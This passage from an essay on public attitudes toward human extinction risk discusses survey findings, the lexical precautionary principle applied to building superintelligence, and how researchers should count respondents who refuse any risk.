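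Some people don't think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad. Another 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. A few yes votes on a ballot like Kruger's may therefore come from people who don't feel they are giving anything up.

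The same study gives some reason to doubt that most people place survival above everything else. When Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In another survey, participants ranked it sixth on average among eight goals, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Someone who gave survival infinite weight should say that any chance above zero is enough.

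However, failing to prevent extinction is an omission. If protected values are mainly rules about acts, a person could rank health care first and still refuse to press a button that carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. People's thresholds also shifted easily. In a third study by Coleman and colleagues, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, against 20% for the other participants, yet they gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other problems. The highest extinction risk people will accept is probably just as sensitive to the question asked just before it.

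### Should anyone make the trade?

The argument for refusing every risk of extinction rests on three differences between extinction and other disasters. Extinction is irreversible, so nobody can learn from the mistake. It kills everyone, including those who voted against taking the risk. And it leaves nobody to compensate. By contrast, a government that builds a dangerous dam can pay the families of the dead and design the next dam better.

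Critics reply that hardly anything is completely free of extinction risk. Nobody can prove, for example, that a vaccine laboratory has zero chance of releasing a germ that kills everyone. A rule against every such risk would forbid much ordinary technology, and could leave humanity exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. If every available future carries some chance of extinction, nobody can choose to accept no risk.

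Defenders of refusal can answer by dropping the demand for zero risk while still refusing to trade extinction risk for benefits. Coleman and colleagues mention one such approach, a *lexical* precautionary principle, under which people would choose whichever option gives the lowest total chance of extinction and consider cures and wealth only to break ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, with the second letter mattering only if the first letters are the same.

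Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 3% chance of dying out this century without superintelligence. If superintelligence removed those dangers but carried a 10% risk of its own, the rule would forbid building it, whatever benefits it promised. If its own risk were 1%, the rule would require people to build it. This addresses the point about other dangers, because the rule allows people to risk extinction to improve humanity's chance of survival, but never to gain wealth or health. It also permits most ordinary technology, provided the technology protects humanity at least as much as it endangers it.

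The lexical rule is still awkward because it would require people to give up every cure in the world to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Iliev and colleagues describe a similar objection to infinite values in general, that anyone who really held one would have to devote all their time and money to it. A defender of the rule could ignore differences in risk smaller than, say, one in a million, but that amounts to admitting that survival has a finite value, even if an extremely high one. The threshold would also have to apply to all such risks combined, because a thousand separate risks of one in a million add up to about one in a thousand.

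The case for refusing every extinction risk, however small, is weak, but the case against Kruger's gamble doesn't depend on it. Someone can reject a 10% risk and still accept a one-in-a-million risk, which is a hundred thousand times lower, for a large enough benefit.

### Counting the people who refuse

Researchers who ask for the highest acceptable risk must decide how to count people who answer "none", and the choice can change the main result. In a hypothetical group of ten people, six would accept risks of up to 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% for utopia, and the other four would accept none. The median limit is 1.5% if the refusals count as zero and 3.5% if they are excluded.

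Follow-up questions show that the four had different reasons. One holds a protected value, so that person's limit really is zero. Another would accept 0.1%. A third doubted the benefits but would accept 5% if they were certain. The fourth distrusts the pollsters and won't give a number under any conditions, which leaves nine usable answers.

| Treatment of the four refusers | Mean limit | Median limit | Would accept a 2% risk |
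|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all four | 6.7% | 3.5% | 83% |
| Count all four as zero | 4.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Use their follow-up answers | 5.0% | 2.0% | 67% |

Dropping the refusers turns an even split into a large majority in favor, since they would all have voted no. Counting them all as accepting zero risk is reasonable for predicting a real vote, in which people would vote no out of doubt or distrust as well as principle. But it understates how much risk people would accept if the benefits were as certain as the question states. The follow-up answers are better for estimating that, although the result then depends on leaving out the person who distrusts the pollsters.

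The problem gets worse if researchers reverse the question and ask how many extra years of healthy life would justify a 1% risk of extinction, because someone with a protected value will say that no number is enough. Baron and Leshner point out that a single infinite answer makes the average infinite. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of respondents refuse. In a choice experiment, refusers mostly lower the constant *a*, and the resulting limit may describe an average respondent who resembles nobody in the sample.

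A published result should include how many people refused the trade, their reasons, and the median with and without protest responses. The share of people with a protected value is worth reporting separately because it limits how much support any offer could win. If 30% of voters would refuse the gamble however large the benefit or small the risk, better cures and greater wealth could not raise the yes vote above 70%.
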